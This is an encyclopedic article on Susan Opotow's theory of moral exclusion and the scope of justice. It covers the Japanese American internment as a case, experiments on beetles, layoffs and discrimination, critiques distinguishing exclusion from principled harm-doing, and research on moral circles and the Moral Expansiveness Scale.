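# Moral exclusion: Susan Opotow's account of who is left outside the scope of justice

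## What Opotow meant by moral exclusion

In social psychology, moral exclusion means seeing a person, group or other being as outside the boundary within which fairness applies, called the scope of justice, so that harming them seems acceptable. The American psychologist Susan Opotow gave the idea its standard form in *Moral exclusion and injustice* (1990), and other researchers have since applied it to war, discrimination, schooling and the treatment of animals. The concept is meant to explain harm done by people who do not think they have done anyone an injustice.

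The wartime removal of Japanese Americans is an example. In early 1942, a few months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Army began to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the West Coast. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, issued his first proclamation on March 2. It made the western halves of Washington, Oregon and California a military area. According to a reference article from Salem Press, all persons of Japanese ancestry living there were to leave "in the interest of military necessity". More than 120,000 people, both citizens and foreign nationals, lost their liberty. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had disobeyed an exclusion order. The officials in charge defended the policy as a proper wartime measure, and the federal government did not apologise until 1988.

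The psychologist Donna Nagata studied the internment for a 1990 issue of the *Journal of Social Issues* devoted to moral exclusion. Opotow edited that issue and opened it with her account of the idea.

### Sources and definition

Opotow built on the work of two older colleagues. Morton Deutsch, who taught at Columbia University, where Opotow took her doctorate in 1987, had written about the scope of justice since the 1970s. Most research on justice examines what people regard as a fair share or a fair procedure, but Deutsch asked the prior question of whom they think fairness is for. In a later address, *Oppression and Conflict*, Deutsch (2002) asked who is entitled to fair outcomes and fair treatment by belonging to one's "moral community", and he noted how far the answers vary. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and theologian, counted every living creature as a member, and some Buddhists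 count all of nature, but most people include far less. The phrase "moral exclusion" came from Ervin Staub, a Hungarian-born psychologist of genocide, who used it in 1987.

Opotow writes that moral exclusion occurs when people see an individual or a group as outside the boundary "in which moral values, rules, and considerations of fairness apply". They see those they exclude as "nonentities, expendable, or undeserving", so harming or exploiting them "appears to be appropriate, acceptable, or just".

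"Nonentity", "expendable" and "undeserving" describe rather different states of mind. A nonentity is hardly noticed, as when nobody asks what a new motorway will do to the people camping under the old one. Someone expendable is noticed but counts for so little that almost any goal outweighs them. People who see someone as undeserving have already passed judgment on them. Opotow groups all three together because they have the same practical result, which is that the person doing the harm doesn't see it as a question of justice.

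*Justice seems not to be for all*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, sets out the three attitudes that make up inclusion in the scope of justice: believing that considerations of fairness apply to another person, being willing to give them a share of the community's resources, and being willing to make sacrifices for their good. Someone can hold one of these attitudes without the others. A taxpayer may insist that an enemy prisoner get a fair trial and still refuse to pay anything for his comfort. A person can therefore be partly inside the scope of justice, which the word "boundary" tends to obscure.

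### How exclusion comes about

Opotow proposed two main causes of moral exclusion. One is conflict, because as it becomes more severe, people have more to gain from thinking that their opponents have no claim on them. The other is the feeling that "they" have nothing to do with "us". Deutsch gives an example in which conflict destroyed a sense of connection. Before Yugoslavia broke up, the Serbs, Muslims and Croats of Bosnia belonged more or less to one moral community and treated one another with some civility. Then power-hungry politicians set off civil strife, vilifying the other groups became a political tool, and neighbours committed atrocities against neighbours. He adds that depression, upheaval and war generally leave vulnerable the groups that a society already keeps at a distance.

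Slides from the Society for the Study of Peace, Conflict, and Violence, the peace psychology division of the American Psychological Association, trace the tendency toward moral exclusion to habits of mind that everybody has. People sort others into categories. They blame a stranger's bad conduct on his character and their own on circumstances. They assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They also like to believe the world is just, which implies that anyone who suffers has probably earned it.

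*Political Violence as Moral Exclusion* (Ofreneo and de Vela, 2006) takes its account of the symptoms of moral exclusion from a chapter Opotow published in 2001. People see the excluded as psychologically distant and as nonentities who deserve neither fairness nor resources, and they feel no obligation or responsibility towards them. Oppression of the excluded then comes to look normal, which makes it hard to notice for people who see them this way. In the same chapter, Opotow also names some of the criteria people use to decide whom to exclude, including gender, ethnicity, religion, age, mental capacity, sexual orientation and political affiliation.

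Opotow also described a progression that starts with a conflict of interest. Group categories then become important, people attach moral justifications to them, and unfair procedures follow and lead to harm. The internment of Japanese Americans fits this sequence fairly well. The conflict was the war with Japan, on top of decades of organised anti-Asian politics along the coast. The category was ancestry, which included both immigrants and their American-born children; the columnist Walter Lippmann wrote of a "fifth column" on the coast. The justification was military necessity. The procedure was a set of blanket orders, with no charges or individual hearings, and families on the West Coast lost their homes, businesses and freedom as a result.

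Hawaii allows a rough check on the two causes. Japan had already attacked the islands and, as the history magazine American Heritage points out, the danger of another attack was much greater there. Yet the authorities let most residents of Japanese descent keep their homes and jobs. If the severity of the conflict alone had determined policy, Hawaii's should have been harsher than the mainland's.

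In *Personal Justice Denied*, the federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians examined the difference between Hawaii and the mainland. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of Hawaii's population, against a "scant two percent" on the coast. Anti-Asian feeling existed in Hawaii too, but well-organised groups had not spent years promoting it. On the mainland, the commission found "widespread ignorance of Japanese Americans", as quoted by Higgins for the Warfare History Network. This seems to fit Opotow's second cause, a lack of connection. The commission also gives a less flattering explanation: locking up more than a third of Hawaii's people would have disrupted the economy. An employer who spares people because he needs their labour has not necessarily decided that fairness applies to them. Opotow later studied usefulness directly, in an experiment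 about a beetle. Hawaii is therefore evidence against conflict being a sufficient cause of exclusion, but it leaves open whether connection or economic convenience protected people there.

### What might prevent it

In "Deterring Moral Exclusion", her closing article for the 1990 issue, Opotow hoped that dissent and pluralism could counter moral exclusion. Dissenters can interrupt its progress by saying that the excluded people have a claim to fairness, ideally before the unfair procedure has become routine. Pluralism works more slowly, because people who are used to living with difference have less reason to see it as a threat. Along the same lines, the Society for the Study of Peace, Conflict, and Violence advises people to welcome critique, set up channels of communication that will survive a worsening conflict, and watch for the symptoms of moral exclusion.

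There was some dissent in 1942, but little from people who could have stopped the evacuation. Salem Press records no opposition from public or civilian leaders after DeWitt issued his proclamation. Inside the government, a naval intelligence officer named Kenneth Ringle had concluded that most Japanese Americans were loyal and called the mass evacuation unwarranted and unwise. In the Korematsu case, Justice Frank Murphy dissented from the Court's ruling and called the exclusion order an "obvious racial discrimination". His dissent did not change the outcome, but later critics could still use it. Decades later, Minoru Masuda, a professor at the University of Washington, quoted it in *Japanese Americans*, his testimony in favour of redress.

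Opotow also warned that dissent can narrow the scope of justice. The prevailing view may be more generous than the dissenters' view. Early in 1942 the Justice Department and the War Department had not agreed on whether to remove anybody. The push came largely from elected politicians in the West. According to American Heritage, California's governor, Culbert Olson, its attorney general, Earl Warren, and the mayor of Los Angeles took the lead, while the Army's officers on the coast did not. These men were speaking out against what they saw as official complacency. Warren, who went on to become Chief Justice, later regretted his testimony for removal as contrary to "our American concept of freedom and the rights of citizens", as quoted by Higgins. Encouraging people to speak up is therefore not enough to protect an outsider group, because the protection depends on what the dissenters argue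 for.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several other concepts cover some of the same ground, and writers often run them together with moral exclusion.

Prejudice is a negative attitude towards a group, and a person can hold it while still keeping members of that group inside his scope of justice. A juror who dislikes the defendant's ethnic group, for example, may still insist that the prosecution prove its case. A person can also exclude people without being prejudiced against them. A shopper may feel no ill will towards the people who sew her clothes and yet find it absurd that their wages should concern her.

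Dehumanization means seeing people as lacking human qualities, as when propagandists likened Jews and Tutsis to vermin. It can lead to exclusion, but exclusion can also happen without it. *Dehumanization, demonization, and morality shifting* (Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano, 2011) distinguishes it from demonization, in which the enemy appears evil. People don't usually think of vermin as evil, and a demonized enemy keeps his human intelligence and will, which is partly why he seems so dangerous. Dehumanization also doesn't always lead to exclusion. A surgeon may think of a patient's body as a machine during an operation and still be scrupulous about the patient's consent. And for anyone who draws the boundary as widely as Schweitzer did, lacking human qualities is no reason for exclusion.

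The concept closest to moral exclusion is moral disengagement, developed by the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura. Self-reproach normally stops people from doing wrong, and Bandura lists the ways they switch it off. They find a noble purpose for the act, or a euphemism for it. They pass responsibility upwards or spread it around, play down the damage, and dehumanize or blame the victim. One of his examples is an executioner who thinks of his job as "babysitting". The executioner may well believe that the condemned man has a right to a lawyer, an appeal and decent food. He needs the euphemism because he does regard the man as someone who matters. Disengagement concerns a person's conscience about an act, whereas exclusion concerns the moral standing of the person harmed. If exclusion is complete, there is no self-reproach to switch off. In practice the two overlap, since dehumanizing the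 victim could also be a symptom of exclusion. Bandura shares Opotow's view that ordinary people are capable of terrible acts, which he told Stanford News require "conducive social conditions rather than monstrous people".

Mere thoughtlessness is also different from moral exclusion. Someone books an upstairs room for a meeting, forgetting that one colleague uses a wheelchair. When told, she is embarrassed and moves the meeting. Her embarrassment shows that she thought fairness applied to him all along. If she had replied that he could read the minutes, and been puzzled that anyone minded, moral exclusion would be the better explanation.

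This last contrast, between thoughtlessness and exclusion, is less secure than the others. Opotow also applied her idea to structural violence, which is harm such as poverty or political repression that ordinary institutions produce, often with no identifiable culprit. Many people who keep such institutions running have never considered the victims, and might be embarrassed if somebody told them. If they count as excluders, then thoughtlessness on a large enough scale is exclusion, and the distinction needs a test that works for a whole society, not just one organiser.

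### How much one definition can cover

Opotow was explicit that her definition is broad and covers mild forms as well as severe ones, "from genocide to discrimination". This breadth is useful because genocides begin with mild forms of exclusion, and a single concept lets researchers study how a society moves from one form to another. Staub, in *The Roots and Prevention of Genocide and Related Mass Violence*, traces mass killing to difficult conditions of life, conflict between groups, and cultural traits that include a history of devaluing the victims. Researchers can already examine that history while the group is still only losing jobs and being insulted in the street. Deutsch likewise discusses the killings in Rwanda alongside what he calls lesser forms of exclusion, the barriers that keep women, the elderly or people with disabilities from full participation in society.

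The drawback of this definition is that it gives very different situations the same label. An employer who rejects applications with foreign names would very likely call the police if he saw one of the applicants being beaten. He excludes the applicants from his rules about fair hiring but still applies his rules about assault to them. A *génocidaire* recognises no rule that protects his victims. Saying that both have placed someone "outside the boundary" suggests a single boundary, but the employer has drawn several in different places. It also suggests that his attitude is a milder form of the killer's. That may be true, but it is a claim about causes, and the definition does not establish it.

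Opotow's wording raises a further difficulty. If harming the excluded can appear "just", then whoever harms them is applying a notion of justice, and judging them "undeserving" also requires one. In the internment case, Korematsu had a trial and appealed to the highest court in the country, where Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that military necessity overrode his claim, which concedes that he had one. Opotow's definition allows us to say either that the Court placed him outside the scope of justice or that it placed him inside and then decided badly against him. Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2011) later distinguished these readings in *Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion*.

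It would also be circular to infer exclusion from harm and then explain the harm by exclusion, so the attitude needs separate evidence. Opotow called for empirical research into the causes and progression of exclusion, most of which had not been done in 1990.

### Describing and judging

The concept describes whom people exclude from their scope of justice, which does not by itself settle whom they ought to include. For example, saying that a farmer places slugs outside his scope of justice states a fact about the farmer. Whether this is a fault is a separate question, on which Schweitzer and most gardeners would disagree.

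Two people could agree on every finding about who excludes whom and still disagree about whether slugs belong inside the scope of justice. The terminology makes this easy to forget, since Opotow put "injustice" in her title and Deutsch lists moral exclusion among the forms of oppression. Their examples are mostly slavery, genocide and persecution, where hardly any reader needs an argument that the victims belonged inside. There is such an argument, but it comes from outside psychology. In the case of the internment, it came from the Constitution and from the fact that the internees had done nothing to forfeit its protection. Santa Clara University's *Who Counts?* treats the boundary of the moral community as an ethical question from the start, and asks, for example, what we owe to the poor of our own country. Any answer depends on a view of moral status, that is, of whether and how much a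 being's interests ought to count for its own sake.

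## Experiments on exclusion and the dispute over what they show

Opotow tested her idea on attitudes to a beetle. This was a sensible choice because most people will say that fairness applies to an ethnic minority, whatever they think, but hardly anyone is embarrassed to admit that they have never considered whether it applies to a beetle.

### The beetle experiments

For *Animals and the Scope of Justice* (1993), Opotow gave 363 high school students a textbook-style article about the bombardier beetle. Different versions described the beetle as either similar or dissimilar to people, and as either useful or harmful. According to In-Mind, the useful beetle pollinated plants and acted as a natural insecticide, which was worth $1 billion a year, while the harmful one killed crops and ate stored grain, at a cost of $1 billion a year. The students then judged two cases in which human interests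 conflicted with the beetle's. In the low-conflict case, it was questionable whether people needed the beetle's habitat.

Usefulness and low conflict both widened the students' scope of justice. Similarity had no consistent effect. When conflict was low, students who saw the beetle as similar to people were more likely to think that considerations of fairness could apply to it, but when conflict was high, similarity narrowed the scope of justice. This fits poorly with the view that a sense of connection protects outsiders. Perhaps a creature that resembles us seems more like a rival when our interests conflict with its own.

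Opotow (1994), in *Predicting Protection*, then examined whether the scope of justice is a mediator, meaning that how people see the beetle affects whether they think fairness applies to it, which in turn affects how well they treat it. She had 432 high school students allocate a resource to a beetle and rate attitudes that marked out their scope of justice. If students give more to a needy beetle because its need leads them to think that fairness applies to it, the effect of neediness should shrink or disappear once the analysis accounts for their scope of justice.

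As Opotow expected, students who saw the beetle as needy were more likely to include it and to protect it, and the scope of justice mediated the effect. Contrary to her expectation, students who thought the beetle intelligent tended to exclude it and protect it less. Students who saw it as complex tended to include it but did not protect it any more than others did. Opotow had treated intelligence and complexity as two aspects of similarity, which is apparently too coarse a term for whatever affected these students.

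Usefulness had a strong, direct effect on protection that did not depend on the scope of justice. Students seem to have looked after a useful beetle much as they would look after a good tool, and protection of this kind lasts only as long as the usefulness does. The finding is in tension with the 1993 experiment, where usefulness did widen the scope of justice. It fits the economic explanation of Hawaii's wartime policy, though results about a beetle may not apply to plantation workers.

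### Layoffs

The psychologist Joel Brockner studied human targets in an article for the 1990 journal issue that Opotow edited. His participants were employees who had kept their jobs while their employer laid off others. According to In-Mind's summary, they cared little about whether the procedure was fair when those laid off were not their peers, but cared more when the victims were similar or close to them.

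Brockner's study is closer to Opotow's definition than the beetle experiments are, because it concerns whether people care about fairness itself. A student can have many reasons for giving a beetle some land, but an employee who doesn't care whether a dismissal followed a fair procedure is showing more or less the attitude Opotow described.

The result has other possible explanations. Employees who see someone like them fired without warning learn something about their own prospects, so their concern about procedure may be self-interest. They may also think that the people fired from another department deserved it. In-Mind cites research by Heuer and colleagues (1999), which found that even respectful treatment may not seem fair to people who think the recipient doesn't deserve it. In that case, the employees are applying a standard of fairness to the victims and judging that they don't meet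 it.

### Hafer and Olson's critique

In 2003 the Canadian psychologists Carolyn Hafer and James Olson reviewed this research in *An Analysis of Empirical Research on the Scope of Justice*. They argued that the studies had not shown that exclusion from the scope of justice explains why usefulness, conflict and similarity affect how people treat others, though they did not deny the effects themselves.

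Often the researchers did not measure exclusion, the supposed mediator. They varied some feature of the target, observed worse treatment, and inferred that exclusion linked the two, which is circular.

Researchers who did measure the scope of justice combined it with other attitudes. Of the three attitudes that make up inclusion, only the belief that fairness applies is about justice. The other two, willingness to share resources and willingness to make sacrifices, are very close to the behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain. If a questionnaire combines all three, and students with high scores then give more to a beetle, this may partly show that students who say they are willing to give do give.

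Hafer and Olson also argued that other explanations, chiefly deservingness, fitted the findings equally well. A student who reads that the beetle eats stored grain may refuse to protect it for either of two reasons, and her questionnaire answer would be the same for both. She may think that fairness has nothing to do with beetles, in which case Opotow's account is right about her. Or she may think that the beetle has some claim to its habitat but that people who need the grain have a stronger claim, so it is fair to put them first.

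To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to vary a fact that matters only to someone thinking about fairness. For example, the experimenter could tell half the students that people have already taken most of the beetle's original habitat, and tell the other half that people have taken none. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of beetles, the damage they do and the value of the land. A student who is weighing claims might decide that the beetle has already lost enough, while one who thinks fairness irrelevant to beetles would have no reason to change her answer. Varying how badly people need the land would not work as well, because what people lose by protecting the beetle matters to both kinds of student.

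It would also help to ask the student what she thinks is owed to the beetle afterwards. If she believes its claim lost to a stronger one, she may want the beetles moved elsewhere. The experimenter could also measure how deserving she thinks the beetle is separately from whether she thinks fairness applies to it, to see which better explains the refusal.

Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2010) compared the two explanations in *Deservingness, the scope of justice, and actions toward others*. In their first two studies, they varied the target's usefulness, its similarity to the participant, and the degree of conflict between them, the same factors as in the beetle experiments. The results gave some support to deservingness and none to the scope of justice. In a third study, they examined whether exclusion might occur only under fairly extreme conditions.

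This is the most direct evidence against Opotow's account of how these factors work. But Hafer and Olson were both on the team, so it is not an independent check on their critique, and failing to find exclusion in a mild laboratory situation doesn't show that there was none in Rwanda. Still, if exclusion occurs only in extreme cases, ordinary discrimination needs a different explanation.

### Two meanings of exclusion

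A year later, Olson and colleagues proposed that researchers had been using one name for two things. The first is believing that moral principles, such as those of justice, do not apply to certain people. The second is denying people the good treatment that others get, in the belief that this is morally justified, when outside observers think it is not. Olson and colleagues call this second kind "principled harm-doing" in the title of their 2011 article. Someone who does it still applies justice to the people harmed, but believes that justice permits or even demands the harm.

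A 2006 study by Coryn and Borshuk, described in In-Mind, seems to belong under principled harm-doing. American participants either included a Muslim American family in their scope of justice or excluded it. Those who excluded the family often justified this by pointing to the terrorist attacks on the United States, and much of what they said was about revenge. The reasoning was terrible, because the family had nothing to do with the attacks, but revenge is an idea about what people deserve. Someone who thought justice had no bearing on Muslims would not need to appeal to revenge.

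Principled harm-doing, as Olson and colleagues define it, depends partly on the observer. A judge who sentences a prisoner counts as morally excluding him only if somebody else thinks the prisoner didn't deserve the sentence. A researcher who uses "exclusion" in this sense has therefore already taken a view on how people ought to treat the target. Exclusion from moral principles does not depend on the observer in this way.

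Olson and colleagues ran two experiments and obtained evidence "compatible with" both meanings. They also found what they call preliminary evidence that some of the supposed causes of exclusion are more likely to lead to one kind and some to the other. These results leave more room for Opotow's idea in its strict form than the 2010 result did. But evidence compatible with a process is weaker than evidence that the process occurred.

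The distinction also matters to anyone trying to prevent harm. A factory owner who has never thought about the village downstream may only need to meet the people who live there. An owner who thinks the villagers are thieves and deserve dirty water has already considered them, and has to learn that they stole nothing. Accusing him of abandoning justice will probably make him angry, because he believes he is upholding it. Olson and colleagues mention that attempts to reduce harm-doing can themselves cause conflict.

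### Instrumental and moral violence

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, drew a similar distinction and tested it in five experiments. In instrumental violence, people harm someone to get something else and don't particularly want the victim to suffer. In moral violence, they harm someone because they think he deserves it. Rai and colleagues predicted that dehumanization would make only instrumental violence easier. People who want a murderer punished want him to feel the punishment and understand why he is being punished, so they have to see him as having a mind.

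For this reason Rai and colleagues measured dehumanization by asking participants to rate how far the victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate, rather than by whether participants called anyone vermin. All participants were recruited online in the United States. In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop labour and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). How much humanity participants saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was almost uncorrelated with their approval of executing the murderers or killing the soldiers (−0.01).

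These practices differ in many ways, so the second experiment, with 101 people, asked only about drone strikes. Participants who saw innocent Iraqi civilians as less human were more in favour of strikes that also killed them (−0.34). For strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists, there was no significant relationship (0.11).

The next experiment was meant to show cause and effect. Rai and colleagues told 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read about John, who was 29, ambitious and imaginative, but insecure. The rest read only about a "man". On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break the thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the nameless man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to break it as a punishment was about the same for both, at 4.04 and 4.13.

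This experiment supports the theory less strongly than it seems to. The theory predicts that the description should matter more for money than for punishment, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). Leaving out a man's name and personality is also a mild form of dehumanization, and the result may only mean that people are kinder to strangers they know something about.

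The last two experiments reversed the order and have firmer statistics. Rai and colleagues had 352 people imagine a stranger, and some of them also imagined pricking his finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 rated his humanity at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among those who imagined no harm. Those who imagined doing it to punish an evil stranger rated him slightly higher than the no-harm group did, but the difference was not significant. In the final experiment, with 362 participants, the stranger was asleep, which makes people credit him with less of a mind. This time, imagining the punishment clearly raised his rating, from 2.98 to 3.60, perhaps because participants had to credit him with a mind before they could punish him.

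The experiments support the view that harm can happen in at least two ways, and that people can do harm on principle without dehumanizing the victim. They do not directly show that instrumental harm depends on moral exclusion. The researchers did not ask participants whether fairness applied to the stranger, and Rai and colleagues say that perpetrators of instrumental violence see it as unethical themselves. A man who breaks a stranger's thumb for $2 million, knowing that it is wrong, has given in to temptation without placing his victim outside the scope of justice. Giving in to temptation is neither of the two things that Olson and colleagues distinguished.

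Phillips's *'They're Not True Humans'* adds a further complication. In an experiment with 413 people, Phillips described either a human being or an alien, who was either good or evil. Participants then rated how natural it sounded to say that the character was human in the biological sense but, in a deeper sense, "not a true human after all". The average rating was 4.41 out of 7 for an evil human being and 3.28 for an evil alien. People can evidently accept that a killer is biologically human and still find it fairly natural to say that his character makes him not truly human. Rai and colleagues would not have detected this by asking whether he can plan and feel pain. Moral violence may therefore involve a denial of humanity that follows from condemning the victim and does not deny his capacity to think and feel.

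### Measuring the boundary directly

Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia (2013) gave the best answer to Hafer and Olson's complaint about measurement. For *Restricting the scope of justice to justify discrimination*, they wrote a five-item questionnaire on whether principles of justice extend to Brazilians, Portugal's largest group of immigrants. One item reads, "The principles of justice of Portuguese people are applicable to Brazilian immigrants". A separate scale measured support for discriminatory policies, such as heavier sentences or higher health service charges for Brazilians.

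In the first study, with 185 university students, prejudice predicted support for these policies with a standardised coefficient of 0.61. This fell to 0.46 when the analysis included the scope of justice, which suggests that a narrow scope accounts for part of the link between prejudice and discrimination. But the scope of justice predicted discrimination only among students who strongly believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve, with a coefficient of 0.38. Among students who believed this least, the coefficient was 0.12 and not significant.

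Lima-Nunes and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse and found that it worked too, so students may support discrimination first and then narrow their scope of justice to excuse it. They lean towards their original order, partly because that model explained slightly more of the variation. But the two models explain variation in different outcomes, so the comparison is weak evidence for that order.

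They therefore ran two experiments, with 89 and 88 students. In one, some students read answers endorsing a restricted scope of justice, supposedly from another student. In the other, some built a paragraph from sentences expressing the same view. The students also read either a text about how just the world is or a neutral text. The table shows their average support for discriminatory policies on a scale from 1 to 7.

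| | Just-world text, restricted scope | Just-world text, control | Neutral text, restricted scope | Neutral text, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.86 | 3.32 | 2.77 | 3.31 |
| Second experiment | 3.73 | 2.84 | 3.39 | 3.43 |

In both experiments, the restricted view increased support for discrimination only among students who had just read that the world is just. Among those who had read the neutral text, it made no significant difference.

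It is less clear that the students came to share the restricted view. The researchers checked this in the second experiment by having them pick out the sentences related to the earlier tasks, which shows that the students remembered the sentences but not that they believed them. Some of the items are also ambiguous. Someone who thinks Brazil and Portugal have different ideas about justice might agree that Brazilians and Portuguese "do not share the same principles" of justice, but still hold that a Portuguese court must treat a Brazilian fairly. Although a factor analysis separated the items on prejudice from those on the scope of justice, scores on the two scales correlated at 0.58.

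The dependence on belief in a just world suggests principled harm-doing. People who thought justice did not apply to Brazilians would not need to be reminded of it before they discriminated. These students seem to have wanted to be fair and to have found a reason why unequal treatment was fair. In their In-Mind article, the same three researchers list their own study under exclusion that the excluder regards as justified, and Brockner's under exclusion in which justice seems irrelevant.

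Lima-Nunes and colleagues answered part of the critique by measuring beliefs about whether justice applies and keeping these separate from willingness to give or make sacrifices. They did not measure how deserving the students thought Brazilians were, so deservingness, the main rival explanation, could still explain their results. Olson and colleagues compared the two explanations in 2010 and found more support for deservingness.

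Some newer research still uses the idea without measuring it. *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status through virtue…* (Boukarras, Placidi and colleagues, 2025) cites moral exclusion as a reason people might lie more readily to some opponents than to others. In an online card game, 151 participants could win points by misreporting which card an opponent had drawn. They lied less to high-status opponents who had earned their position by helping others than to those who had earned it through dominance or competence. Afterwards the participants rated the opponents' status and qualities and their own emotions towards them, but not whether fairness applied to these opponents. They may have lied less to the helpful opponents simply because they thought helpful people deserve the truth.

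The Moral Expansiveness Scale is now widely used to measure how far moral concern extends, but concern is broader than fairness. People can be very fond of a dog without ever considering whether they treat it justly.

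## Moral circles and the status of animals

The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or a society gives moral concern. Like Opotow's scope of justice, the concept at first had an inside and an outside. In *The Expanding Circle*, a work of philosophy first published in 1981, Peter Singer (2011) argues that altruism began as a biological drive to protect kin and community, and that reasoning has since extended it to others. In his account, the circle has widened from family and tribe to nation and race, is beginning to include all human beings, and ought to go on to include animals.

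Singer's epigraph comes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described the same widening of the moral circle in 1869. In a passage that Graham and colleagues (2017) quote at length, Lecky calls morals "a question of proportion or of degree", rather than treating the circle as a matter of in or out. Psychologists were slow to adopt this view.

### From a boundary to a scale

The first researchers to measure moral circles asked people either to mark the beings they would include or to cross out those they would exclude. People who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include, according to a review by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish someone who would give a stranger a kidney from someone who merely thinks that strangers shouldn't be tortured.

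Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, built a scale to measure how widely and how strongly a person extends moral concern. Respondents place 30 beings, three from each of ten categories, into four zones. Beings in the inner circle score 3, and the respondent feels personally responsible for how others treat them. Those in the outer circle score 2, for moderate concern and a much weaker obligation. Those on the fringes score 1, for minimal concern and no obligation. Anything outside scores 0, because concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical". The total, which measures moral expansiveness, can range from 0 to 90.

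Suppose that a woman called Helen fills it in.

| Category | Helen's placements | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member 3, close friend 3, partner 3 | 9 |
| Her own group | fellow citizen 2, neighbour 2, co-worker 2 | 6 |
| Revered people | charity worker 2, soldier 2, national leader 1 | 5 |
| Marginalised people | person with an intellectual disability 2, LGBT+ person 2, refugee 2 | 6 |
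| Other groups | person of another religion 2, supporter of the opposing party 1, foreigner 1 | 4 |
| Highly sentient animals | dolphin 3, chimpanzee 2, cow 1 | 6 |
| Less sentient animals | fish 1, chicken 1, bee 1 | 3 |
| Environment | national park 2, old-growth forest 1, coral reef 1 | 4 |
| Plants | redwood 1, apple tree 0, rose bush 0 | 1 |
| Villains | murderer 0, terrorist 0, child molester 0 | 0 |
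| Total | | 44 |

Helen's total of 44 is close to the average of 44.21 among the 117 Americans in the first study by Crimston and colleagues. Her neighbour Martin could reach the same total by putting fourteen of the fifteen law-abiding humans in the inner circle, the fifteenth in the outer circle, and everything else outside, which would mean he had no concern at all for a chimpanzee.

The total also doesn't measure whether Helen thinks fairness applies to these beings, which is what Opotow wanted to know. She gives the murderer 0, but she may still insist that he have a lawyer and an honest jury, which would put him inside her scope of justice. Her 3 for the dolphin, like many people's fondness for their dogs, may involve no thought of fairness. The scale includes the sacrifices involved in caring about a being, as Opotow's account of inclusion does, but none of its four zones mentions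 fairness.

History has examples of the same gap. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) point to the Titanic, where women and children went first into the lifeboats at a time when American women had no national right to vote. Men of that period would have scored women very high on a measure of moral concern.

At the other end of the scale, a zero can mean either indifference or hostility. *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, an online essay on moral progress, suggests that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, treating the destruction of enemy soldiers or a plague of insects as good in itself. Helen's 0 for the rose bush means indifference, but her 0 for the terrorist may mean that she wants him to suffer, which is closer to principled harm-doing than to a belief that justice has nothing to do with him.

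To test whether scores were related to willingness to make sacrifices, Crimston and colleagues asked 289 Americans to imagine a dictator who would wipe out a group, anything from the people of their home town to ants or redwoods, unless a volunteer died in its place. People with higher scores were more willing to die. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.16) but remained after controlling for seventeen other measures, including empathy. The scenario was imaginary, however, so participants risked nothing by volunteering.

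A preprint, *Deconstructing the Moral Circle*, separates two judgements that the scale's zones combine: granting that a being has rights, and feeling obliged to act on them. In three studies with 1,256 participants, people granted rights more readily than they accepted obligations, particularly towards humans, and only the obligations reliably predicted willingness to help. This is partly to be expected, because accepting a duty to help is close to saying that one will help. Hafer and Olson criticised a similar overlap in the early research on the scope of justice. Still, the result means that a society can grant rights widely even if its members intend to do little to uphold them. The studies measured willingness to help, though, and moral exclusion is mainly about harm. Someone who thinks that a cow has a right not to be beaten, but feels no duty to rescue one, may still refrain from beating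 it.

### Whether the circle grows

The review by Marshall and colleagues collects evidence that, in some respects, children's moral concern starts broad and narrows with age. Many psychologists have assumed instead that it expands from family to strangers, as Singer argues it has over human history.

In one study, American children aged five to nine and a group of adults chose between saving people and saving animals. The children tended to save two dogs over one person, whereas the adults saved one person over even a hundred dogs. Children valued pigs slightly less than dogs but still tended to save ten of them over one person. In another study, children heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry, and said whether a parent, friend or stranger who was there had to help. Younger children in Germany and the United States thought all three had to, while older ones thought only parents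 did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought all three had to help. In Uganda, older children were even more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers must help, so the narrowing seen in Germany and the United States is not simply part of growing up.

Marshall and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that young children may say everyone must help everyone because they don't yet understand how demanding helping can be. If so, children come to think less can be asked of people as they grow older, but they may care about strangers as much as before. The review also covers only judgements, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In some studies, older children give more stickers to strangers than younger ones do. So the findings count against the idea that moral concern always starts with the people closest to us and spreads outward, but they don't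 establish that it generally declines with age.

Much of the recent argument about adults' moral circles has been about politics. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz and colleagues (2019) found that American liberals expressed more concern than conservatives for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation. A chart from that research became a meme. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used it to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

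Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested in two ways whether people who care more about distant beings care less about close ones. First, participants rated each kind of being on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, where rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower. In a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and four online samples totalling 3,201, concern for distant beings did not go with less concern for close ones. In a new sample of 899, participants also received 100 points of concern to divide up, and a trade-off appeared because the total was fixed. According to Dolan, liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly fewer to family and friends. People across the political spectrum still put family and friends first, and ideology often explained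 only one to three per cent of the variation in concern for distant beings.

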